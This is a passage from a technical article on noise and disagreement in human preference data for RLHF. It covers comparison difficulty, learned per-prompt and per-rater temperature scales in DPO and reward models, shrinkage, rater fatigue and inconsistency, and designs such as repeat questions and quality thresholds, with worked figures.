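Recent economic theory places the difficulty in the pair. Kevin He and Paulo Natenzon study models in which the probability of choosing A over B increases with

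[r(A) − r(B)] / d(A, B),

where d is a distance between the options. For a given gap in value, similar options are easier to compare. Because the direct distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance through B, the theory also makes a prediction that an analyst can test. If most people choose A over B and most choose B over C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the smaller of those two majorities.

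Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang measure the distance by adding up the absolute differences in each attribute, weighted by importance. Suppose again that accuracy is worth 2 per unit and warmth 1. If one answer is half a unit more accurate and otherwise identical, the gap and the distance are both 1, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible. If it is two units more accurate but three units less warm, the gap is still 1, but the distance is 7, so the ratio is only 1/7. In their experiments, measures of this kind predicted people's errors, their inconsistency and how unsure they felt.

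The theory implies that raters will agree much more about a draft and its corrected version than about two answers that make different trade-offs. A fixed-scale reward model would then infer a larger gap for the correction even if the true gaps are equal. But the theory needs a list of attributes, which a survey designer has and a reward model developer usually doesn't.

### Why raters disagree about an item

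So far, the noise has been error around values that everyone shares. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether disagreement between raters is usually of this kind. It used two data sets, MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs of answers each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs each judged by three to five. Leaving aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent, raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

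The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them into ten causes. The table shows the most common ones, which overlap because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
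| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt read "Pretend you are a postgresql server." The first answer described the server in the first person, while the second started acting as the server. Someone who prefers the first answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Disagreements about errors in an answer look most like noise, since a rater can easily miss a false statement. But the researchers assigned these causes by interpretation, and when three of them coded the same pairs separately, they agreed only moderately. Asking the same raters to choose again would give better evidence, because someone who prefers short answers should pick the short one again.

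If the conclusion is right, correcting for noise can do harm. Suppose 62% of raters prefer the short answer to a question. An analyst who attributes the narrow majority to a scale of 0.25 will infer a reward gap of 2. With λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot will give the short answer 88% of the time instead of 62%. But if the other 38% really want the detail, their choices were not errors, and the correction only favors the majority further.

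A fixed-scale reward model can't distinguish divided opinion from shared opinion either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model trained to predict average HelpSteer2 scores scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. For pairs that most raters called a tie, the difference was 0.86 points.

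They then trained models that give each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation, v. The reward gap follows a normal distribution with variance

v(A)² + v(B)² − 2ρv(A)v(B),

where ρ is the correlation between a rater's opinions of the two answers. Suppose the true gap is 1 and both values of v are 2. If the opinions are unrelated, 64% of raters will pick the better answer. If the correlation is 0.9, 87% will. Two similar answers can therefore be easy to compare even if each is divisive, much as in the economists' theory. During training, the researchers set ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

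The training labels also recorded how strong each preference was. The model treated a gap below 0.5 as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed thresholds give the standard deviations a unit, which they would lack if the labels recorded only which item won.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often each model picked out the divisive pair when given one divisive pair and one on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 50%.

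| Reward model | Finds the divisive pair, MultiPref | Finds the divisive pair, HelpSteer2 | Predicts the preferred answer, MultiPref | Predicts the preferred answer, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 43.8% | 48.9% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and deviation, winners only | 54.9% | 57.3% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and deviation, graded labels | 61.5% | 58.2% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

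The model with graded labels was the best of the three on every measure. It is still a weak detector of disagreement, and a developer who used it to filter the training data would discard many pairs on which raters agreed.

### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues treat noise as a property of the prompt and estimate it as part of DPO. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets record the strength of each preference on a scale from 1 to 3. The method uses this number, m, as the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one.

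1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot chatbots, each on four of the groups. The pilots use the margins but a constant scale of 1.
2. For each comparison, use the pilot that did not train on that prompt to calculate λD − m. As before, D is log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. This residual is positive if the pilot favours the chosen answer by more than the margin.
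3. Fit a small network that turns a prompt into a scale α. Its loss is the average of −log σ(α × residual), plus a penalty of 0.01 times the average of (log α)². The network receives a 64-number summary of the prompt and sometimes its subject area, but not the answers. The scale must stay between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
4. Freeze the network and use its scales to train the final chatbot. Neither the network nor the pilots are needed after that.

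The margin can go in either of two places in the final loss:

advantage-only: −log σ(αλD − m)

whole-residual: −log σ(α[λD − m]).

Suppose the margin m is 2 and the scale is 0.5. In the advantage-only version, the lead λD must reach 4 to meet the margin, because the lead is halved before the comparison. In the whole-residual version, the lead must reach 2, as on any other prompt, but the gradient at that point is half what it would be with a scale of 1. The advantage-only version makes sense if "much better" means that the difference is large compared with the rater's uncertainty, and the whole-residual version is right if it refers to the size of the difference itself. Khorasani and colleagues found that strong preferences were a little more likely to match another rater's, but this result is consistent with both meanings.

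Their most successful method adds length normalisation to the whole-residual version. A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer answers tend to have larger values of D. The method divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens, both when fitting the scale and in the final training.

In the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3. A separate Skywork reward model judged its answers against those of a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO. The table shows how often each method won, counting ties as half a win. The researchers used the 400 prompts to compare variants and the 800 to confirm the results.

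| Method | Scale | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Constant | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Margin, whole-residual | Learned | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Margin and length normalisation | Constant | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Margin and length normalisation | Learned | 68.00% | 65.31% |

Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the effect of the learned scale, which adds 6 points on the smaller set and almost 9 on the larger one. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the chatbot with the learned scale beat the one with a constant scale 57.69% of the time (95% interval: 54.31% to 61.00%).

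Results were similar with a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard test. After an adjustment for length, the model trained with the learned scale beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers 21.62% of the time, compared with 17.83% for the constant scale and 16.39% for ordinary DPO.

The benefit is less clear without length normalisation, where the learned scale added only about one point at this model size. The advantage-only version won 54.50% and 53.31% of the time, less often than the constant scale. But with a smaller model of 1 billion parameters, both versions beat the constant scale by at least 5 points on each set of prompts.

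Another reason for caution is that each chatbot in the main comparison came from a single training run, and the intervals only reflect the choice of test prompts. The main judge is also a reward model, and an earlier Skywork model scored 49.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test of finding the divisive pair, so some of the wins may come from prompts on which people would have been split. Khorasani and colleagues also did not retune the competing methods exhaustively. This matters more for claims that their method beats the competing methods than for the comparison with a constant scale.

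### What the learned scale measures

Khorasani and colleagues give two examples in which the learned scale differs between prompts for a reason other than the raters' noise, and they do not equate the two.

The first involves answer length. Suppose two prompts have the same margin, the same average length and the same lead per token, and that this lead matches the margin for an answer of average length. The only difference is that lengths vary more on one prompt. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the residuals on that prompt are more spread out, some above zero and some below. A lower scale reduces the loss from this spread, so the network gives that prompt a lower scale. Length normalisation removes the difference in this example because it makes every residual zero.

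In the other example, the residuals are all equal. Suppose two prompts both have a residual of 0.55. With a scale of 1 on each, the average loss is 0.456. With a scale of 2 on one and 0.5 on the other, the geometric mean is still 1, as required, but the loss falls to 0.431, even after the penalty. The loss curves downward in this range, as it did for the heteroskedastic logit, so raising one scale reduces the loss more than lowering the other increases it. If the network can distinguish the prompts by any feature, it can fit better by giving them different scales for no reason connected to the raters.

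The pilots' own errors also affect the scale. If a pilot has learned little about legal questions, the network will tend to lower the scale for those questions, even if the raters were perfectly consistent.

An earlier version of the method gives perhaps the clearest sign that better chatbots don't require a good measure of noise. It trained the network to predict how widely the raters' strength labels were spread on each comparison. On prompts outside the network's training data, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. Yet the 1-billion-parameter chatbot trained with these scales beat DPO 56.00% of the time on the 400 prompts and 54.44% on the 800, while a constant scale with the same margins won 50.50% and 50.62%. The predicted scales seem to have helped even though they contained almost no information about disagreement between raters, but they helped less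 than the best method did.

### Rules that adapt the temperature during training

Some methods adjust the temperature without any model of the raters. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, change the multiplier λ in the DPO loss from one batch of comparisons to the next:

λ = λ₀[1 + a(M − M₀)].

Here λ₀ is the usual value, M is the average of λ₀D over the batch, M₀ is a running average of M, and a sets how strongly the rule responds. When the chatbot already gives the chosen answers a large lead, the multiplier rises and makes further updates more cautious. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly comparisons with unusually large or small leads.

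The idea came from an experiment by Wu and colleagues. The original pairs in Anthropic's HH data contain two fairly similar answers, so they made easier pairs by replacing the rejected answer with one from a small, weaker chatbot. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut one model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher λ helped on the easier pairs.

Using a separate multiplier for every pair gave worse results. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the answers that raters had chosen in the HH data.

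| Share of easier pairs | Ordinary DPO | One λ per pair | One λ per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17% | 49.18% | 57.68% |
| 40% | 29.15% | 16.82% | 34.92% |

Wu and colleagues explain that unusual pairs get extreme multipliers, which make their leads even more extreme. Averaging over a batch dampens this effect. The rule can also fail in other settings. When Khorasani and colleagues tried it on HelpSteer3 with the 8-billion-parameter model, it won only 8.63% of comparisons with DPO and produced answers more than twice as long. On HelpSteer2 with the smaller model, it won 57.59%. Limited tuning may partly explain the poor HelpSteer3 result.

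The λ in this rule is not an estimate of the scale, because it depends on what the chatbot has learned so far. It therefore changes during training, while the raters' votes stay the same.

Another approach keeps the scale fixed and varies the margin, the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for role-playing chatbots with a larger margin when the reward model's own language model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

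Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do give every pair its own number, τ, and divide the reward gap by it, as if it were a temperature. But they also multiply the loss by τ:

loss = −τ log σ([r(chosen) − r(rejected)]/τ) + cτ.

Training picks the τ that minimises this loss, within fixed limits. The constant c is negative in the case considered here, so a large τ can sometimes lower the loss. If a share p of raters would choose A, the best reward gap is τ log(p/(1 − p)). The best τ is at its lower limit when the vote is close and at its upper limit when it is lopsided.

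Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 5, and c is −0.3. For a pair that splits 62% to 38%, this loss shrinks the gap from 0.5 under the ordinary loss to 0.05. For a pair that splits 98% to 2%, it widens the gap from 4 to 20. Hong and colleagues note that this scaling is the opposite of a temperature, which would be high for the uncertain pair.

In three simulated robot tasks, the method raised the best return by 6% to 28%. The labels in those tasks came from the true rewards, so these gains are not evidence about human noise. In a dialogue test with Llama-2 7B, a variant of the method won 56.00% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 53.38%. On human comparisons of summaries, τ was higher when raters had reported more confidence.

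Whether adaptive scaling brings the rewards closer to people's values depends on why a vote is close. If the answers are about equally good, shrinking the gap between their rewards does little harm. On the technical prompts in the earlier example, however, the true gap was 2, and only 62% of raters picked the more accurate answer because judging was hard. The ordinary loss already reduces that gap to 0.5, and adaptive scaling with these settings would reduce it to 0.05.

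## Noise that changes with the rater

A hard prompt is hard for everyone who judges it, but noise can differ between raters. When it does, a model that estimates each rater's noise also changes how much each rater's opinion counts.

### How a scale becomes a weight

A model can give each rater k a scale α_k, so that the rater picks A over B with probability σ(α_k[r(A) − r(B)]). As in the heteroskedastic logit, when two answers are equally good, halving a rater's scale halves the gradient of the vote's log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap and cuts the vote's Fisher information about that gap to a quarter.

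If all raters share the same values, this weighting just makes the estimates more precise. But suppose that each rater has their own true gap, g_k, between the same two answers. When the gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the two kinds of reward model settle on different averages:

fixed scale: average of α_k·g_k

rater-specific scale: Σ α_k²·g_k / Σ α_k².

The fixed-scale model already gives more influence to consistent raters, because their votes are more lopsided. Modelling the noise squares that advantage. Suppose careful raters with a scale of 1 slightly prefer a short answer, while hurried raters with a scale of 0.5 prefer the long one by the same amount. It takes two hurried raters to cancel out one careful rater under a fixed scale, and four when the model accounts for the difference in scale.

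The rule of a quarter holds only near a tie. One vote provides α²p(1 − p) units of information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability that the rater picks the better answer.

| True gap | Scale 4 | Scale 1 | Scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A very consistent rater is the best judge of a close comparison. But if one answer is clearly better, that rater will pick it almost every time, whether the gap between the answers is 2 or 4. How often a noisier rater mistakenly picks the worse answer is better evidence of the gap's size.

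*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses differences in teachers' noise to decide whom to ask. For each comparison, the learner calculates which teacher's answer would most improve its estimate of the reward. This is often a less consistent teacher, and the method did better than always asking the most consistent one. However, it assumes that every teacher's scale is known in advance.

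### Estimating everyone's scale at once

Choices alone do not determine a rater's scale, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. But if two raters share the same rewards, their choices can determine the ratio between their scales. Suppose one such rater picks the better of two answers 98% of the time and the other 73%. Their standardised gaps are 4 and 1, so the first rater's scale is four times the second's.

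In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimate the rewards and the raters' scales together, without calibration data. When they tested the method with agents that acted on the learned rewards, it performed better than assuming that all raters were equally consistent.

A similar model can rank chatbots on leaderboards where people compare two answers. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a scale for every rater along with a score for every chatbot. The scales must add up to 1, which fixes the unit and prevents the ranking from reversing. Leaderboard operators can then warn or exclude raters whose scale is below a threshold, and reward the others in proportion to their scales. In simulations with disrupted raters, the method cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of the traditional method's.

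The same paper proves that a higher estimated scale means closer agreement with the overall ranking, which is different from agreeing with oneself. Suppose half of all comparisons are between answers that differ by one unit of clarity, and half are between a short answer and a long one. Every rater values clarity at 1. Brevity has a value of 1 for 70% of raters and −1 for the other 30%, who like detail. Every rater's true scale is 1, and the data are unlimited.

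| Reward model | Weight on clarity | Weight on brevity | Scale of the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 1 | 0.37 | 1 (assumed) |
| Separate scale for each rater | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The raters who like detail agree with the shared reward on clarity and oppose it equally strongly on length, so the single scale that fits them best is zero. The model therefore treats their choices as random and gives no weight to any of their votes, including those on clarity. With λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot will give the short answer 73% of the time instead of 59%. If a leaderboard paid raters by their scales, these raters would earn nothing, although they are exactly as consistent as everybody else.

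### Raters who know some subjects better than others

A single scale per rater cannot represent a doctor who judges medical answers well and legal ones badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let each teacher's scale vary with the comparison. They simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise and used their feedback to train agents on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

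| Who answers, and which clips they compare | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, clips the reward models disagree about | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Best teacher, clips the reward models disagree about | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
| Best teacher, similar clips | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Best teacher, combination of both criteria | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Asking the best teacher clearly helped with walking. The improvement in balancing is less certain because the results varied widely between runs. Showing teachers similar clips is useful because no teacher is good at comparing clips from two different areas of expertise, but if the clips are too alike, the teacher's answer reveals little.

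The experiment gave the learner the true scales, which nobody knows for real people. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lets the scale depend on the teacher and the type of question, and treats the scales as known. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring a teacher's expertise from how much their answers to similar questions vary, but describe their early attempts as challenging.

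### Raters with few labels

Estimating a rater's scale takes more votes than many raters supply. Suppose a rater's true scale is 1 and the reward model correctly puts every gap at 1. There is a 21% chance that the rater's first five votes all go to the better answer, and the best-fitting scale is then infinite. Even after twenty votes, the 95% margin of error is roughly a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

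The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. Suppose τ² is 0.25 for the logs of the raters' scales. After twenty votes, V is also about 0.25, so the rater's own record gets half the weight. After a hundred votes, that record gets 83% of the weight.

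Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to PRISM, using the scores from 0 to 100 that people gave to chatbots' answers. Some people score everything generously, and some use more of the range than others. The method gives each person an offset and a slope:

score = offset + slope × reward + error.

It shrinks both numbers without changing the reward model. The table shows how far the predicted scores were from the scores that 1,394 people actually gave, on ratings not used in the fitting.

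| Calibration | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| Same offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Individual calibration with shrinkage cut the error by 8.58% compared with using the same calibration for everyone, but only with at least five ratings per person. With about three, it did worse than the common calibration. Without shrinkage, individual calibration needed twenty ratings per person to match the common one.

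This result applies to ratings, not choices. Shrinking the offsets alone cut the error by 7.46%, while shrinking the slopes alone cut it by 0.74%. An offset cancels when the same person compares two answers, so most of the benefit is irrelevant to a reward model trained on comparisons. The calibration also leaves the order of two answers unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy at predicting the preferred answer was 68.34% with or without individual calibration. On MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons, a formula based on the method predicted a 17.96% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.47%.

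The slope is different from the scale of choice. Someone who scores every answer between 45 and 55 has a shallow slope but may be perfectly consistent. If people chose whichever answer they would score higher, their scale would depend on the slope divided by the spread of their errors. The method assumes that everyone has the same error variance. Raj also reports that the slopes in PRISM vary mainly because people value different things, not because of noise in their ratings.

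Individual calibration improved predictions for 71.9% of people and made them worse for the rest. Shrinkage has the strongest effect on people with few ratings, so a minority group that supplied few ratings would lose much of what made its ratings distinctive. Raj recommends checking for this where unusual raters matter. Six demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in offsets and slopes, so a function of rater characteristics, like the scale in Liu, Lu and Sun's reward model, could not have replaced the individual estimates here.

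### Fatigue and learning during a session

The scale can also change within one person. Researchers who run choice surveys test for this by letting the scale depend on a question's position in the survey. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, for instance, compares the last four of eight questions with the first four. A lower scale in the second half suggests fatigue, and a higher one suggests that people have learned how to answer.

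The evidence for fatigue is mixed. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for changes in scale in five surveys. They found no fatigue, according to *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef that asked each person 22 questions. The Swedish study also cites evidence that people draw finer distinctions as they answer more questions. But *A Systematic Test for Identifying Inconsistency, Learning and Fatigue Effects* (2015) cites research suggesting that fatigue may be much stronger in online surveys than in postal ones.

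*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that the noise increased over three batches of questions, and attributed this to fatigue. But it also narrowly rejected the hypothesis that preferences were the same in all three batches. Under Swait and Louviere's procedure, an analyst who rejects that hypothesis does not go on to test whether the noise differs.

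*Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses about their shifts, shows the same difficulty. Over twelve questions, nurses became more averse to losing whole weekends, while their preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. If only the scale had risen, all these effects would have grown by the same proportion. According to the study, the nurses' preferences may have sharpened, or they may have been tired or changed their strategy, but its design cannot separate these explanations. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) point out more generally that learning and fatigue may change people's tastes as well as their noise.

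Chatbot raters may spend a day reading long answers, so fatigue could well be worse for them than for people answering ten or twenty short questions. Fatigue does the most harm when prompts are ordered by subject. If technical prompts always come last, a reward model with a fixed scale will make the raters' tiredness look like a lack of interest in accuracy. Shuffling the prompts prevents this without any model of fatigue.

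### Inconsistent raters and judgements of harm

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person rated two similar prompts, or two answers to them, at least 15 points apart.

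| Data | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Median person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but reports 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median person's rate fits that larger set much better. The matching also relied on the prompts, so some pairs may contain different answers that a careful person could reasonably score differently.

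The clearest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers themselves classified the cases and judged which requests were equivalent.

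To study the consequences, they used a different measure, based on the 36 themes in PluriHarms, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from random selections of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates requests on that theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means those ratings vary about as much as a random selection would.

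The more consistent half of raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than the other half's. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65, so less consistent raters tended to be more permissive. The abstract describes the 13-point difference as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but it is the difference between the two halves. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

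The abstract also reports that filtering raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% is the sum of these (28 of about 150 prompts), filtering out the inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 changes, or about 11% of prompts. Drawing from a randomly chosen half would also change some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

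The finding about permissiveness also depends on the measure. Someone who gives a mild request about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 90 may have a high ratio because they distinguish carefully between requests. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 100 has a ratio of zero for that theme, and so looks both consistent and strict. Random answers could also contribute to the finding, because they average about 50. If attentive raters average more than that, inattentive ones will seem permissive.

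Even so, the result shows that a developer who dropped or down-weighted the less consistent raters in these data would get stricter harm labels, whether or not anyone had decided that the chatbot should be stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Demographic and psychological characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not use them to screen for inconsistency in advance. In the study's statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio and the person for only about a tenth, so a single scale per rater would miss most of that variation.

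### Weak preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that somebody who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. In a random utility model with a scale of 1, that choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, which is the gap a reward model with that fixed scale infers.

A model with rater-specific scales may mistake a mild opinion for a strong one expressed inconsistently. Suppose a person mildly prefers A, while the other raters pick A 98% of the time. The model may conclude that this person has the same preference gap as the others, 4, but a scale of only about a quarter. If it then applies that low scale to all of the person's votes, they will also lose influence on subjects they care about a great deal.

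Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model could not handle all this, because extra noise parameters do not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to something irrelevant such as the wording. They are right that a scale cannot do this. But the absence of a preference is less of a problem in comparisons than in ratings. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, the votes will split evenly and the reward model will correctly infer a gap of zero. The harm comes when people without a preference consistently favour one answer because of its position or wording, or when their votes dilute those of people who do care.

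A developer can also estimate the scales without using them to determine how much each rater's values count. When two options are nearly tied, dividing each rater's loss by α_k² gives everyone's gap equal weight again. This makes the estimate less precise because it relies more on noisy votes. The weights also need an upper limit, because a rater who answered completely at random would otherwise get an enormous weight.

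## Extra data that separate noise from preference

Comparisons alone reveal only the standardised gap, so every estimate of a scale depends on an assumption about what people value. Other kinds of data let a developer replace that assumption with one that may be easier to defend or check. Some are easy to collect, such as repeat answers to the same question or response times.

### Asking the same question twice

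Suppose 80% of the votes on a pair of answers go to A. Every rater may be picking A with probability 0.8, or 80% of raters may always pick A while the others always pick B. Asking every rater again distinguishes the two cases. A rater who picks A with probability 0.8 makes the same choice twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while raters with fixed opinions always repeat their choice.

Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Let p be a rater's own probability of picking A, m the share of all votes that go to A, and s the share of choices that raters repeat. Then

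variance of p between raters = m(1 − m) − (1 − s)/2.

With m = 0.8, the variance of p is zero if raters repeat 68% of their choices and 0.16 if they repeat all of them. If they repeat 84%, it is 0.08, so half the variation in the votes comes from lasting differences between raters and half from each rater's inconsistency. Two rounds of questions identify only the mean and variance of p. The developer has to ask each question more than twice to learn whether raters fall into two camps or spread out evenly.

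Repeated choices do not separate noise from a weak preference, since they measure only the standardised gap. A choice probability of 0.8 could come from a gap of 1.4 with a scale of 1 or a gap of 5.5 with a scale of 0.25.

The method also assumes that people choose afresh each time. If raters remember their earlier answer on half the repeats, the repeat rate rises from 68% to 84%, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that half the variation comes from lasting disagreement. A longer wait between repeats reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds. Raters can also repeat errors. A rater who falls for a fluent but false answer today will probably fall for it next month, and one who always clicks the left-hand answer looks perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the positions.

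Existing data sets contain a few repeats by accident. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer very different scores. But they selected those cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how often people score an answer the same way twice.

### Questions with a known answer

Developers can also mix in pairs for which they already know the better answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with these "gold label" annotations as one possible check on raters' work.

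A test pair can consist of two answers that are identical except that one names the wrong capital city. If two raters care equally about getting capitals right, their accuracy on such pairs gives the ratio between their scales. Finding each scale also requires knowing the reward gap between the answers, which Ghosal and colleagues made known by telling people what to value.

These estimates are useful only if the scale carries over from the test pairs to the real ones. It may not, because questions with a known answer tend to be easy. A rater who reliably picks the correct answer about a capital city may still guess when comparing two proofs. Raters who recognise a test question may also take more care over it.

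Very easy test pairs measure how often a rater clicks the wrong answer by accident, not how the rater handles close calls. With a gap of 8 and a scale of 1, a rater should pick the worse answer about once in 3,000 comparisons. If the actual error rate is 3%, nearly all the errors must be stray clicks.

On matters of taste, a gold label is just the designers' opinion. A rater who disagrees with it will look noisy, so a developer who removes raters with too many unexpected answers will remove dissenters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, developers handle choices like this in very different ways, and often explain their reasons only partly or not at all in their technical reports.

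### A feature whose value stays the same

A developer can assume that people value some feature equally in two settings, instead of assuming that the scale is the same in both. In the earlier example, that feature was clarity, and the assumption implied that the scale on technical prompts was a quarter of the scale in chat.

Any error in the assumption makes the inferred rewards wrong. If people actually cared half as much about clarity on technical prompts, its effect there would be an eighth of its effect in chat. The analyst would then infer a scale of 0.125 instead of 0.25, and a weight on accuracy of 4 instead of 2.

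Economists often use price as the constant feature, since a franc buys the same things whichever train somebody takes. A developer could do something similar by paying raters a small bonus for choosing one of the two answers. But a rater who turns down the bonus to pick the better answer partly shows how much they care about doing the job properly.

Another option is to plant a feature, for example by adding the same kind of spelling mistake to one of two identical replies. But a spelling mistake is about as easy to spot in a long proof as in small talk, whereas a logical error is not. If raters pick the clean version 73% of the time in both settings, the analyst will wrongly conclude that proofs are as easy to judge as small talk. The method therefore assumes that the scale is the same for every feature within a setting, and that the planted feature has the same value across settings. Planting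 several different features partly checks this, because they should all give the same ratio of scales.

### Two quality thresholds

People can also judge answers one at a time. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. They apply these to the Gaussian reward model, in which an answer's value varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation v. The rater picks whichever answer has the higher value at that moment, so

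P(A over B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √(v(A)² + v(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Comparisons alone do not identify r and v, for the reason given earlier.

Now let t₁ be the low threshold and t₂ the high one. The answer passes them with probabilities

q₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/v) and q₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/v).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − t₁ = v·z₁ and r − t₂ = v·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, which gives

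v = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + v·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer passes them 93.3% and 69.1% of the time. If its scores are normally distributed, their mean is 1.5 standard deviations above the low threshold and 0.5 above the high one. The standard deviation is then 2/(1.5 − 0.5) = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2. The high threshold alone would not have been enough, since an answer with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 also passes it 69.1% of the time.

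The calculation uses the thresholds as its unit of measurement, so it works only if they stay in the same place for every prompt. If raters placed both thresholds twice as far from zero on technical prompts, every mean and standard deviation there would come out at half its true size, and noise could again not be separated from preference. With only two thresholds, a normal distribution can fit any two pass rates exactly, so a third threshold is needed to test whether the distribution is really normal.

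The noise in judging one answer may also differ from the noise in comparing two. A rater in a strict mood might fail both answers and still be certain which is better. The formula above treats the two values as independent, so it would overstate the noise in that rater's comparisons.

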